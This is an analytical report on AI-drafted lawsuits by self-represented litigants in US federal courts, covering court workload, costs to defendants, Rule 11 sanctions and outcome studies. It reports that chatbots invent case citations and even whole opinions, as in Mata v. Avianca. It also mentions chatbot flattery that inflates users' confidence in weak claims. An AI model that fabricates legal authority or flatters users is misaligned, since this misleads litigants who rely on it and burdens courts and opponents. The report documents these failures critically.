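Three months later Sauve sued again with help from ChatGPT and Claude. This complaint was neatly typed, and he added 50 other filings, including a "Case Law Synthesis" of decisions that he believed supported him. According to TechSpot, court staff had to read every filing, and a clerk had to caption each one and enter it on the public docket. The district's chief judge, Patrick Schiltz, then dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling.

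Schiltz wrote that a plaintiff cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to search them for a claim. He ordered the court to shred anything else it received from Sauve without notifying Sauve. Sauve, who was living in his car, said he would use AI to write filings good enough for the Supreme Court.

This is an unusually clean comparison because the same man sued over the same grievance, first without AI and then with it. AI therefore did not create the dispute or bring him to court. It made his second suit tidier and much larger, but good drafting could do little for a suit like this because federal courts do not hear appeals from state divorces, and people generally cannot sue judges for damages over their rulings.

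Sauve is also far from typical. The average self-represented case had about 23 docket entries in its first 180 days, including the court's own. A few plaintiffs like him could take up a lot of a small court's time, but his case is poor evidence about the other 41,000 suits people filed without a lawyer in a year.

Schiltz has direct experience of what he called an "existential threat", but immigration detention petitions are also putting pressure on his court. He said in Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Detention Cases Weigh on Courts, Months After Spike* (2026) that the court had received over 1,200 of these petitions in the first six months of the year, compared with 12 two years earlier. In all of FY2025, the court received about 420 to 440 self-represented suits from people outside prison, depending on the data source.

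### When AI saves the judge time

Judge Braswell of Colorado told MIT Technology Review that she gets through AI-drafted motions faster than ones litigants write themselves, and the article reports that many other judges find such cases easier to rule on. Some self-represented litigants submit handwritten filings that take a while to decipher. Braswell has also noticed that litigants at hearings used to mumble when she asked why they wanted a particular piece of evidence, but now answer confidently because they have rehearsed with a chatbot.

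Braswell and Schiltz could both be right, because a court can handle one clear motion faster than one illegible motion, but not 50 clear motions. With 2.58 times as many entries, a court would spend the same total time only if each entry took 61% less time on average. To keep the work per case constant, each entry would have to take about 27% less time.

A 27% time saving seems possible where a typed argument replaces a handwritten one, but a 61% saving does not, especially since judges have to check AI-drafted papers for invented cases. Many entries, such as notices and scheduling orders, already take little time, so there is little to save on them. AI has therefore probably increased the total work that self-represented suits create, even if some individual cases now take less. This is only an inference from counts, because nobody has published measurements of how long judges spend on these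 papers.

### What it costs the other side

Defendants also bear some of the cost. Kristin White, a partner at Fisher Phillips, told Strom that an employment case against a self-represented plaintiff can cost 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical one. These plaintiffs demand larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over discovery. White has one such case in an appeals court and thinks it would already be over if the plaintiff had hired a lawyer.

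Minh Vu, a partner at the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, defends businesses against disability-access claims. Her team had handled at least four cases against plaintiffs using AI since mid-2025. She called them "scorched-earth litigations" in which replies to the firm's filings arrived within an hour. A lawyer who brings such claims has to consider whether a motion is worth the time, but a plaintiff using a chatbot hardly needs to, and the defendant still pays a lawyer by the hour to respond.

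A defendant in a Nevada civil rights case made the same complaint in court. Mealey's *Judge Finds More Likely Uses Of AI, Denies Reconsideration* (2025) quotes the defendant's objection to an "inequity in effort", in which the plaintiff made a few clicks and the court and the other parties then had to search the record for errors.

Defendants can sometimes recover part of this money, but usually only if the plaintiff has behaved badly. In a California suit over website names such as "a.com", the defense lawyers asked for more than $210,000 for time spent dealing with fake citations and what the judge called "bad faith" litigation. The judge awarded a little over $66,000. Even after winning an award, a defendant can collect only what the plaintiff is able to pay.

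All of these figures are impressions from a handful of cases, reported by lawyers who defend companies. They also don't distinguish between good and bad claims. If an employer underpaid a worker, having to pay a lawyer to respond is a normal consequence of the worker's right to sue. The cost is a stronger objection when the claim is baseless or the plaintiff keeps filing the same motion.

### Colorado's forecast of 7,000 suits

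Scott Varholak, chief magistrate judge of Colorado's federal court, expects the court to receive about 7,000 civil filings in 2026, twice its usual number. He blames the increase on both immigration detention petitions and AI-assisted suits by people without lawyers, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026).

The available figures suggest that immigration matters more. Colorado received 39 detention petitions in December 2025 and 157 in March 2026, and the monthly number has not dropped since, according to the regional outlet Rocky Mountain Voice. If the number climbed steadily between those months and then stayed at 157, the total for 2026 would be about 1,800, roughly half of the 3,500 additional filings.

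Self-represented suits are a smaller part of the increase. Shah and Levy's figures imply that people outside prison filed about 618 in Colorado in FY2025, compared with 417 in 2020, the highest year before AI. If the number doubled in 2026, to 1,236, it would be about 820 above the 2020 peak, less than half the estimated number of detention petitions. The other 900 or so filings would have to come from more detention petitions than estimated, or from other kinds of cases.

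The two causes overlap a little, because some detainees have no lawyer and a relative outside could use a chatbot to draft a petition for them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado has a special process for initially reviewing petitions from detainees without lawyers, and has already replaced its order on that process in 2026. Detention petitions can also lead to more work after a ruling. *Federal judge takes no action against ICE in Colorado* (Karlik, 2026) reports that in September a Colorado judge held a hearing on whether immigration officials had been breaking the law in these cases, and took no action after being told that they had made mistakes.

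So far, the court's backlog of old motions has not grown with its caseload. The Denver Gazette's *Colorado’s federal judges slash motions backlog to lowest in years* reports that filings passed 4,000 in 2025, but only 37 motions in civil cases had been pending for six months or more on September 30, the fewest since 2017. This count probably overstates how well the court is keeping up. Federal law requires the judiciary to publish a list of such motions twice a year under each judge's name, which gives judges a strong reason to clear them before the deadline, perhaps by putting off other work. The count also appears to predate most of the surge in detention petitions.

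Immigration cases will make it hard to tell how much AI is slowing courts in 2026. TRAC counted 31,357 detention petitions in the six months to March, or more than 5,000 a month nationwide, while the increase in self-represented suits by FY2025 was about 1,500 a month. Detention petitions are also urgent, and in some districts they are taking precedence over other civil cases, according to ABA Journal's *Rising immigration-related caseload is ‘not sustainable,’ federal judges say* (2026). If ordinary lawsuits start to take longer in those districts, detention petitions will be a more likely cause than AI-drafted suits.

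## Fabricated citations and the penalties for them

Because of AI, judges now have to check whether the court decisions cited in a filing exist, which they rarely had to do before. A fabricated citation refers to a decision that no court issued or a quotation that no judge wrote.

### Why chatbots invent cases

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which text is likely to come next, based on patterns in its training data. Case citations have a rigid format: the parties' names, a volume number, the abbreviated title of the series that published the decision, a page number and a year. *Haines v. Kerner*, 404 U.S. 519 (1972), appears in so many documents that a model can usually reproduce it exactly. An obscure ruling may appear only a few times, so the model learns the format far better than the ruling's details and may fill the gaps with plausible names and numbers. It can also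 invent quotations and holdings (what a court decided) by imitating how judges usually write about a subject.

Some false citations combine real parts. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". Those numbers lead to a real decision, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

Models are very bad at recalling a particular case on request. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models on retrieving or completing citations from memory, and the strongest scored below 7 out of 100. On the tasks that relied most on recall, 20 of the 21 gave specific but wrong or poorly matching answers over 94% of the time. Chatbots make far fewer errors when they draft a document, probably because they can choose which cases to cite and often choose famous ones.

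### How often it happens

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT, each of which had been the default for free users, and checked over 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures cover only nonexistent cases and mismatched names, and exclude real cases that a model misdescribed.

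A low rate per citation can still spoil a lot of documents. If each citation has a chance *r* of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a document with *n* citations contains at least one false one is:

*1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*

If errors occurred independently, a document with ten citations, close to the average in this test, would have a 12% chance of containing at least one error at GPT-4o's rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's. The real figures are probably somewhat lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same documents.

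GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the best current models probably do better. *NitiBench+* (2026), a November test of 33 models on Thai law, found that the best ones almost never cited a nonexistent section of a statute, even from memory. Statutes are an easier test than court decisions because there are far fewer of them. When the models could search the statutes, all 13 proprietary ones had error rates at or near zero, but some small models that rarely or never used the search tool still invented up to 23.8% of the sections they cited.

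Search helps because the model can copy a citation from a real document, but it can still misread the document or miss a better one. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, updated in August 2026, AI agents research questions of US law. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, met every requirement on 55.29% of tasks and scored 90.58% with partial credit. An answer failed if it lacked any required element, so the failure rate isn't a fabrication rate.

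People still quote much higher figures from older tests. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, general chatbots once hallucinated (gave false information) on 58% to 82% of legal questions. *Hallucination-Free* (2025), which used GPT-4 as its comparison, found rates of 17% to 33% for AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. These rates are per question, so they are not comparable with Liu and colleagues' rates per citation. Newer figures for these tools are hard to find. Neither company took part in an October 2025 comparison by Vals AI, according to LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

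### Why a layperson rarely catches it

Many people don't know that a chatbot can make up a case, and the courts may not tell them. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues say that courts' guides for self-represented people do not mention the problem. They give a New Jersey guide from December 2024 as an example.

Someone who does know can look up a citation and read the case for free on CourtListener, which is run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the lookup page handles one citation at a time and does not show whether the case supports the point. Real cases can also be missing from the site. Liu and colleagues' test material included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as false and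 GPT-5 flagged 25%, and a layperson could easily make the same mistake. Commercial databases are more complete but can charge up to $100 per query.

AI can do some of the checking. In the same study, GPT-5 with the ability to search for evidence found 84% of the errors planted in legal briefs, but about six in ten of its alarms were false. Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.8, raised far fewer false alarms but found only 63% of the errors.

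A chatbot that invents a citation can also invent the full opinion when asked for it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known case of this kind, the court asked two lawyers about decisions it could not find. They submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin's database had 2,334 cases worldwide by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The latest available breakdown is from October 12, when Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database and found 1,492 US entries. Of these, 885 (59%) involved self-represented people and 587 (39%) involved lawyers.

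The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and does not think fabrications are a major problem. Liu and colleagues wrote in June that the problem was growing, but they had only earlier data.

The fall is probably real, but the latest figures are incomplete. The database grew by 879 entries between May 17 and November 23. If the second quarter's decisions were spread evenly, only about 700 of those entries are for decisions issued in that period, so the rest are older decisions that Charlotin found late. The counts for recent quarters will presumably grow in the same way.

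*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material and discussed it more than in passing. It also includes a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A fabrication is therefore counted only if someone notices it, the judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. If judges wrote about fewer fake cases, the count would fall even if the number of fake cases did not.

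The database cannot give a rate per filing, because nobody knows how many fabrications went unnoticed or how many filings people drafted with AI. Self-represented people account for 59% of the US entries but only about a sixth of federal cases not brought by prisoners, so they seem to get caught more often per case. This difference is hard to interpret, however, because the database includes state courts and prisoners, and opponents may check a layperson's citations more carefully.

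### Rule 11 and people without lawyers

The main federal rule against false citations is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires a signature on every paper filed with the court. By filing a paper, the signer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing the law, and that its factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to have it once the parties have investigated.

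The rule applies to self-represented people as well as lawyers. A judge first asks whether the signer's inquiry was objectively reasonable, so an honest belief that the chatbot was right is no defense. If the signer broke the rule, the judge chooses a penalty, which must be no harsher than needed to deter a repeat. A lack of legal training matters mostly at this second stage.

Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI, lists several cases involving self-represented people, including *Robinson* in the table below. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Civil Procedure* (2025) reports the school board case.

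| Case | What the person filed | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
| *Polinski v. United States* (2025) | Nonexistent cases in emergency motions | Gave a warning |
| Powhatan County School Board's suit (2025) | At least 42 nonexistent citations across several filings | Struck the filings |
| *Brownfield v. Cherokee County School District* (2026) | Eight false or misdescribed cases in one motion | Fined the plaintiff $500 |
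| *Robinson v. Oglala Sioux Tribe* (2025) | False citations, excessive motions and fabricated evidence | Dismissed the claims permanently |

Fines are uncommon. Using Charlotin's database, Strom reported in early 2026 that at least 24 self-represented people in the US had been fined since mid-2023. By June the database had roughly 630 US decisions about self-represented people, based on figures in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Lawyers tend to pay more when judges penalize them. The median was $3,000 among the 158 lawyer entries with a dollar figure in Vaquill's count, which includes awards of the other side's legal fees.

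Judges disagree about whether to be stricter. One federal judge in Indiana wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct", although that case involved a lawyer. Liu and colleagues argue that tougher penalties could make self-represented people give up AI while opponents with paid databases keep using it. Both arguments have some merit, but a fine can deter only people who know they need to check their citations. Someone who has never heard of a fabricated citation would benefit more from a warning on the court's complaint form.

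### Oscar Brownfield's motion

Oscar Brownfield was a substitute teacher and wrestling coach in Oklahoma. He sued the Cherokee County School District, claiming it had illegally removed him after he complained about discrimination against female athletes. The district asked for judgment without a trial. Brownfield responded with a motion that he had researched with AI. In it, he accused the district's lawyers of knowingly making false claims and asked the court to punish them.

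The lawyers checked his citations and found eight bad ones. Some of the cases did not exist, while others lacked the quoted words or had reached the opposite conclusion, according to the order, which *Well-Reasoned “Hallucination” Analysis* (Berman, 2026) quotes. A magistrate judge ordered Brownfield to explain why he should not face a penalty. He admitted that he had used AI and had not checked the citations, which was enough to violate Rule 11.

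Before the hearing, Brownfield completed a two-month AI course that cost $1,800 and covered fabrications and ethics. He also promised not to use generative AI in that court again. The district's lawyers wanted $7,000, but on March 19, 2026 the judge fined him $500, citing his honesty, the course, the promise and his lack of a lawyer.

Brownfield then asked a district judge to cancel the fine, arguing that precedent entitled self-represented people to "greater leniency". The request failed in early April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). That outcome seems right, since the magistrate judge had already taken his lack of a lawyer into account, and the duty to read self-represented people's filings liberally excuses poor wording but doesn't extend to citing law that does not exist. Despite the fine, he was still preparing for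 trial that month.

### Who does the checking

When a plaintiff cites an invented case, the defendant's lawyer is usually the first to deal with it. The lawyer looks up the volume and page and finds either nothing or a different case. Since one database could be missing a real case, the lawyer may then search by the parties' names and check the court's own records. If the case still does not turn up, the lawyer has to tell the court.

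A law clerk then repeats the search, since the judge cannot take the opponent's word for it. A judge considering a penalty orders the plaintiff to explain, reads the reply, perhaps holds a hearing, and writes a decision. In Brownfield's case, a second judge then had to rule on his request to cancel the fine. None of this work helped decide whether the school district had treated him illegally.

The Oklahoma judge estimated that $500 would pay for about two hours of a defense lawyer's time, or roughly 15 minutes for each bad citation. At that rate, the $7,000 the defense requested for reviewing and responding to the whole motion would pay for 28 hours. The judge's estimate is rough because the lawyers did not separately record the time they spent looking for cases.

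Genuine citations also take longer to deal with, because readers can no longer assume they are real. Newer chatbots add to this work by citing more cases per document and choosing less famous ones. In Liu and colleagues' test, other sources had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 over 500 times, but the typical case from GPT-4o as few as 105 times.

Sometimes the opposing party doesn't notice fabricated citations. Bloomberg Law reported that Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, told an American Bar Association conference about a brief that at first "seemed to make a lot of sense" but cited nonexistent cases. If the judge misses the fabrications too, they can end up in a ruling. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that the documented instances of false citations include some in judges' own orders.

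Even a judge who spots a fabrication can spread it by accident. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the fake opinions to the ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases, added the fake opinion's text with working links to the citations inside it, according to UNC Law Library. They removed the text within days.

### A false citation does not make a claim false

The tenant's complaint against the two police officers needs to state facts but doesn't need to cite case law. If it describes what the officers did and also cites an invented decision, the judge can ignore the citation and let the case go ahead, though the tenant might still get a warning or a fine.

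False citations do more damage later, when the tenant has to answer legal arguments. In *Williams v. Capital One Bank* (2025), the judge permanently dismissed a self-represented plaintiff's case, writing that nonexistent cases had "dramatically" weakened the plaintiff's response to a motion to dismiss because no real authority was left to support it. A plaintiff with a good argument could lose the same way, since judges don't have to find the real cases that would have supported it. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), calls it "a scandal" that AI tools have failed so many people arguing their own cases.

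Other suits with false citations would have failed anyway. Polinski's claims were outside the court's jurisdiction. In *Rubio v. District of Columbia* (2024), the judge warned the plaintiff about apparently invented cases but still read the proposed complaint liberally. The federal claims failed because the plaintiff repeatedly could not state a valid one.

A suit with accurate citations can still be hopeless. Donald Sauve's second suit over his divorce would almost certainly have failed even if every decision he cited had been real and accurately quoted. Charlotin's database is therefore a poor guide to how many AI-drafted suits lack merit. As chatbots invent fewer cases, judges will also lose a fairly easy way to spot careless work. A citation lookup would not catch the mistakes Hicks points to in tests of even the strongest models, which conceded points unnecessarily or relied on rulings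 that a court had since set aside.

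## Whether AI-drafted suits succeed

Few people who sue without a lawyer win a judgment. This was true before chatbots, and Joshua Levy told Law360 Pulse that such wins are still "very, very, very rare". Settlements are much more common, and their number has more than doubled since ChatGPT came out. It is less clear whether AI has changed their chances. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases end in much the same ways as before, while Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismiss complaints flagged as AI-drafted more often than others.

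### The 96% figure

According to ABA Journal, self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017. The figure comes from Mitchell Levy's *Empirical Patterns of Pro Se Litigation in Federal District Courts* (University of Chicago Law Review, 2018), which examined non-prisoner federal cases that ended in a final judgment. (This is not the Levy who worked with Shah.) When only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer, the defendant won 82% of these judgments and the plaintiff won 3%. The 96% figure excludes the other 15%, which had an unknown winner or a judgment for both sides.

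The calculation also leaves out every case that settled or that a judge dismissed because the plaintiff stopped pursuing it. The ABA Journal doesn't mention these exclusions, and it gives the figure right after a count of filings that includes those by prisoners, which Mitchell Levy excluded.

Suppose 100 people sue without lawyers. Judges dismiss 60 of the suits early, 20 settle, 19 end in a judgment for the defendant and one ends in a judgment for the plaintiff. Plaintiffs lose 95% of the 20 judgments, but another 20 plaintiffs settle and may receive some money. These numbers are invented but close to the real pattern before AI, so the 96% figure probably describes only about one case in five.

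When both sides had lawyers, plaintiffs won 51% of judgments, compared with 4% for self-represented plaintiffs. The gap doesn't measure what a lawyer adds, because lawyers choose their cases. Many are paid a share of what the client recovers, so they turn down people who will probably recover nothing. Mitchell Levy thinks this is likely the most important reason, apart from any disadvantage in court, that self-represented people do so badly.

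### Outcomes before and after ChatGPT

Shah and Levy sorted self-represented cases that ended within 180 days of filing into four groups:

| Outcome | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

The shares barely moved, so the researchers concluded that the quality of the cases had not detectably changed. They had expected a decline because, if complaints become easier to draft, the additional ones should be weaker on average than those people would have filed anyway.

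Settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter before AI to over 900 by the second quarter of 2025, and dismissals rose from roughly 1,200 to over 2,500. Altogether, about 2,000 more cases a quarter were ending within 180 days. If the kinds of cases people used to file kept ending as they had before, around 65% of the additional cases ended in dismissal and 25% in settlement. That is about five more dismissals for every two more settlements, only slightly better than the old ratio of three dismissals per settlement.

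Some of the fall in losses from 19% to 13% may come from a change in who lacks a lawyer. Shah and Levy's outcomes appear to cover all self-represented cases, including those in which only the defendant had no lawyer. Such defendants lose most of the judgments in their cases (86% in Mitchell Levy's data), and their share of self-represented cases fell from about 19% before AI to 9% in FY2025. If half of their early-ending cases ended in a loss, compared with 12% of everyone else's, this shift alone would reduce the overall share of losses from 19% to about 15%.

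A 180-day window also shows only how fast cases end. A suit that survives a motion to dismiss usually goes on to discovery, which can easily take longer than six months. If AI were helping people get past that motion and then win or settle a year later, these figures would miss it. Shah and Levy report outcome shares only for this window.

### AI-flagged complaints against the rest

Cohen-Sasson used his score for AI-like writing style to compare complaints filed after ChatGPT's release. The main comparison is between 406 flagged and 1,911 unflagged complaints, all freely written and from civil rights and miscellaneous statutory cases that had already ended.

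| | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 4.4 |

The gap in dismissals is 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 13 points, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is uncertain. The same dismissals account for most of the gap in early endings. About 37% of the flagged cases were dismissed before the defendant answered, compared with 29% of the others. Other early endings, such as quick settlements, were about equally common in both groups, at 10% to 11%.

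The win rates are almost no evidence of how AI affects outcomes. Plaintiffs won only three of the 47 flagged cases that had a clear judgment, or 6.4%. One more win would have raised the rate to 8.5%, slightly above the 8.4% for unflagged complaints (28 wins in 333 judgments). Law360 Pulse reported the 6.4% as the rate at which plaintiffs won lawsuits filed using AI, shortly after reporting that self-represented people win fewer than 1% of cases. The two figures use different denominators. As a share of all 406 flagged cases that had ended, the three wins are 0.7%.

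Flagged complaints had 36.6% more legal citations per 1,000 words than unflagged ones, and 51% more than freely written complaints from before ChatGPT. An invented or irrelevant case counts as much as a good one in these figures. Among complaints on a court's fill-in form, flagged ones had 23% fewer citations than unflagged ones, possibly because a form asks mainly for facts and leaves a chatbot less room to add law.

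### How both findings can be true

Shah and Levy compared two periods, whereas Cohen-Sasson compared complaints within one period. A real difference between complaints may have little effect on the overall dismissal rate. Flagged complaints made up 17.5% of the ended cases that Cohen-Sasson compared. If judges dismiss them 7.5 percentage points more often, that raises the overall rate by only about 1.3 points (0.175 × 7.5). Shah and Levy found a rise of 3 points and reasonably treated it as little change.

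In Shah and Levy's data, dismissals rose while losses fell, and their combined share went from 79% of cases to 76%. Cohen-Sasson's flagged complaints also had more dismissals than the rest but fewer judgments for the defendant, 44 out of 406 (11%) compared with 305 out of 1,911 (16%). Together, dismissals and judgments for the defendant made up 72% of outcomes for flagged complaints and 70% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. These totals assume that no case counts as both, which the paper doesn't make clear. If that assumption is right, flagged complaints fail about as often as others, but sooner.

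Leaving out unfinished cases (right-censoring) could also create much of the gap. Shah and Levy followed each case for 180 days, but Cohen-Sasson included any case that had ended, however recent. Flagged complaints are newer on average because AI use was rising throughout the period, and recent cases that have already ended are mostly quick dismissals.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose judges dismiss half of all complaints after three months and the other half settle after 18 months, whether or not AI wrote them. Of 100 flagged complaints, people filed 50 in early 2023 and 50 in early 2025. Of 100 unflagged ones, they filed 80 in early 2023 and 20 in early 2025. By September 2025, 75 of the flagged cases have ended, 50 of them in dismissal (67%), and 90 of the unflagged cases have ended, 50 of them in dismissal (56%). The dismissal rate is 11 points higher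 for the flagged cases, although AI made no difference to any of them.

Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that right-censoring remains a concern and wants to repeat the analysis when more cases have ended. He could reduce the problem now by comparing only complaints filed in the same quarter, or by following every case for the same length of time, as Shah and Levy did.

Even without this bias, the gap might reflect who uses AI rather than how AI affects a case. Flagged complaints came from newcomers more often, and people suing for the first time may make more procedural mistakes. The flagged share also varied widely between regions, so if judges in the high-AI regions are stricter, flagged complaints would do worse even if AI had no effect. Cohen-Sasson's outcome comparison doesn't adjust for filing experience or region. People with a confused grievance may also be more likely to ask a chatbot for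 help, and might have lost without it.

Errors in the style score, by contrast, make the two groups look more alike than they are, so a true difference could be larger than 7.5 points.

A better test would compare the same claim drafted with and without AI. Donald Sauve's two suits come close to that comparison, but neither had a real chance of succeeding. For now, there is no good evidence that AI drafting improves a self-represented plaintiff's chances, and only weak evidence that it reduces them.

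### Polished complaints that lack facts

Cohen-Sasson offers three explanations for why complaints that look more professional might do worse. One is that a chatbot improves the parts of a complaint that matter least. It can easily add citations and formal language, but a federal complaint depends on facts that the plaintiff has to supply. A tenant suing two police officers, for example, has to describe what they did in the hallway.

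This explains why AI might fail to help, but not why flagged complaints would do worse than unflagged ones. For that, the polished language would have to replace facts that the person would otherwise have included, which might happen. Someone writing alone may just tell the story, while someone who gives a chatbot three sentences may get back six pages of legal conclusions, which a judge has to disregard.

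*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) also argues that benchmarks can mislead, because a model that reasons well about a tidy legal problem may do much worse with a layperson's description. People without lawyers also lack procedural knowledge, so someone with the right legal theory can still miss a deadline or sue the wrong defendant, and may not know to ask about either.

James Tyminski, a defense lawyer in Ohio, told Law360 Pulse about a self-represented plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks she drafted with AI. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the whole case. Tyminski thinks her claim was "viable enough" that she would have recovered something with a lawyer. Lawyers have a reason to say that people need lawyers, but he was conceding that his own client might have had to pay.

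Earlier attempts to help people with paperwork had similarly disappointing results. In a 2011 survey, 87 of 90 federal districts had at least one program for self-represented people, and ten provided software for preparing court papers. Court clerks most often named forms, handbooks and instructions as the most effective help. Mitchell Levy compared districts with and without several of these programs and found no significant effect on who won judgments, nor did he find one from a broader overhaul in the Eastern District of New York. He didn't count settlements, so the programs may have helped in ways he didn't measure. Chatbots are also far more flexible than handbooks, but his findings are a reason to doubt that easier paperwork alone wins cases.

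Some people get results with AI. Nan Zhong, who is suing universities that rejected his son, has partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits, which probably means a judge found at least some of his complaint legally sufficient. He also told Law360 Pulse that AI helped him push back when opposing lawyers threatened to seek their fees from him. Amr Abouelmagd's success at the Supreme Court is weaker evidence. Justice Sotomayor's order resembled the routine denials most emergency motions receive, according to Bloomberg Law, and his ex-wife had no lawyer either.

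### Weaker claims and smaller claims

Another explanation is that AI changes which cases people file. Writing a complaint used to take so much work that people with poor claims often gave up, which Cohen-Sasson calls the "friction filter". If chatbots remove this filter, AI-drafted complaints will include more poor claims, even if each complaint is better than the person would have written alone.

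A claim can be poor because it will probably fail or because little money is at stake, and the difference matters here. Zhang and colleagues model a person who sues alone if the expected payoff covers the cost of drafting. The smallest claim worth filing is then:

*smallest claim = drafting cost ÷ chance of success*

With a 10% chance of success, cutting the drafting cost from $2,500 to $600 lowers the smallest claim worth filing from $25,000 to $6,000. Everyone in this model has the same chance of success when suing alone, so the new suits are for smaller amounts but succeed as often as the old ones. If chances differ between people, the new suits fail more often, because the same cut in cost lowers the chance needed to justify suing over a $30,000 claim from about 8% to 2%.

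AI probably brings in both smaller claims and weaker ones. The smaller claims would fit Shah and Levy's stable outcomes, and the weaker ones would fit Cohen-Sasson's higher dismissal rate. People who sue only because AI made it cheaper should be concentrated among the flagged complaints. The difficulty of suing also screens out people with good claims who cannot write well or have no free time, so removing it won't necessarily lower the average quality of claims.

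### Overconfident plaintiffs

Cohen-Sasson's remaining explanation is that chatbot flattery leads people to overestimate weak claims. Jennifer McCarty, a lawyer at Baker Donelson, told Law360 Pulse that AI "can make a weak or procedurally defective claim look stronger than it is".

Overconfidence and cheap drafting both lead to weaker suits, but they call for different responses. An honest assessment of the odds might deter someone who believes the claim is strong, but it will not deter someone who knowingly files a long shot because it costs almost nothing.

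Settlements rose slightly as a share of outcomes, which is weak evidence against overconfidence as the main cause. If more plaintiffs were refusing reasonable offers, that share should have fallen. But defendants may be offering more, or the most stubborn plaintiffs' cases may still have been open after 180 days.

Cohen-Sasson's data cannot distinguish between the three explanations. Researchers could read dismissal rulings to see how often judges found that facts were missing, have lawyers grade a sample of complaints on merit, or run experiments in which laypeople discuss a claim with a chatbot. Starting with the rulings would probably be quickest, since they are already public.

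### What "meritless" can mean

Much of the argument about court overload depends on how many of the new suits are meritless, which neither study measured. The number of dismissals is a poor measure of this. In *Neitzke v. Williams* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a complaint that fails to state a valid claim is not necessarily frivolous. A frivolous complaint has no arguable basis in law or fact, but a complaint can also fail on a point that reasonable lawyers might dispute. In a passage that Mitchell Levy quotes, the Court also worried that people with fee waivers file so many meritless complaints that "meritorious complaints will receive inadequate attention or be difficult to identify".

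Cohen-Sasson's dismissals include cases outside the court's jurisdiction, cases the plaintiff stopped pursuing, and a leftover category called "other dismissal". This last category makes up about three-quarters of the dismissals in each group and accounts for 5.3 points of the 7.5-point gap between them. It could include both a ruling that the tenant forgot to name the officers and a ruling that a claim is absurd.

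A jurisdictional dismissal is even weaker evidence that a claim lacks merit. If the tenant sues in federal court over the $2,000 deposit, the judge has to dismiss the case, although the landlord may well owe the money. The tenant can usually file the same claim in state court and might win there. The suit still wastes the federal court's time, so a suit can be a burden even when the underlying claim is sound.

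Some suits have no legal merit. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, Lee (2026) reports that lawyers for mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, keep seeing suits from self-represented plaintiffs with fabricated citations and debunked arguments. Better facts or clearer writing will not save a legal theory that courts have repeatedly rejected. A chatbot could make such theories more common if it finds them online and presents them as good law.

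Even a suit that fails can be useful to the person who filed it. In *AI-Fueled Pro Se Suits Pose Rising Risk For Lenders*, Briggett, who advises lenders, uses a Mississippi case, *Harris v. Pinnacle Bank*, to argue that borrowers' AI-assisted filings can complicate and prolong loan enforcement. Lenders see this as a problem, but for a borrower about to lose a house, a few more months in it may be worth more than the filing fee.

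Other suits succeed without a ruling in the plaintiff's favor. When someone sues over a delayed green card and the agency then approves the application, the court has nothing left to decide. The case may count as a dismissal, depending on how it closes and how the clerk records it, even though the plaintiff got everything they asked for.

Settlements are ambiguous too. A defendant who cares only about money should be willing to pay up to:

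*chance of losing × amount at stake + cost of defending the case*

Suppose a claim is for $30,000 and would cost $15,000 to defend. Even if the claim is hopeless, the defendant saves money by settling for anything under $15,000, which lawyers call paying the suit's nuisance value. If the plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning, the claim has an expected value of $12,000, so the defendant saves money on average by settling for anything under $27,000. A $10,000 settlement would therefore be a windfall for the plaintiff with the hopeless claim but less than the stronger claim is worth. Some defendants refuse to pay nuisance value because they fear attracting more suits.

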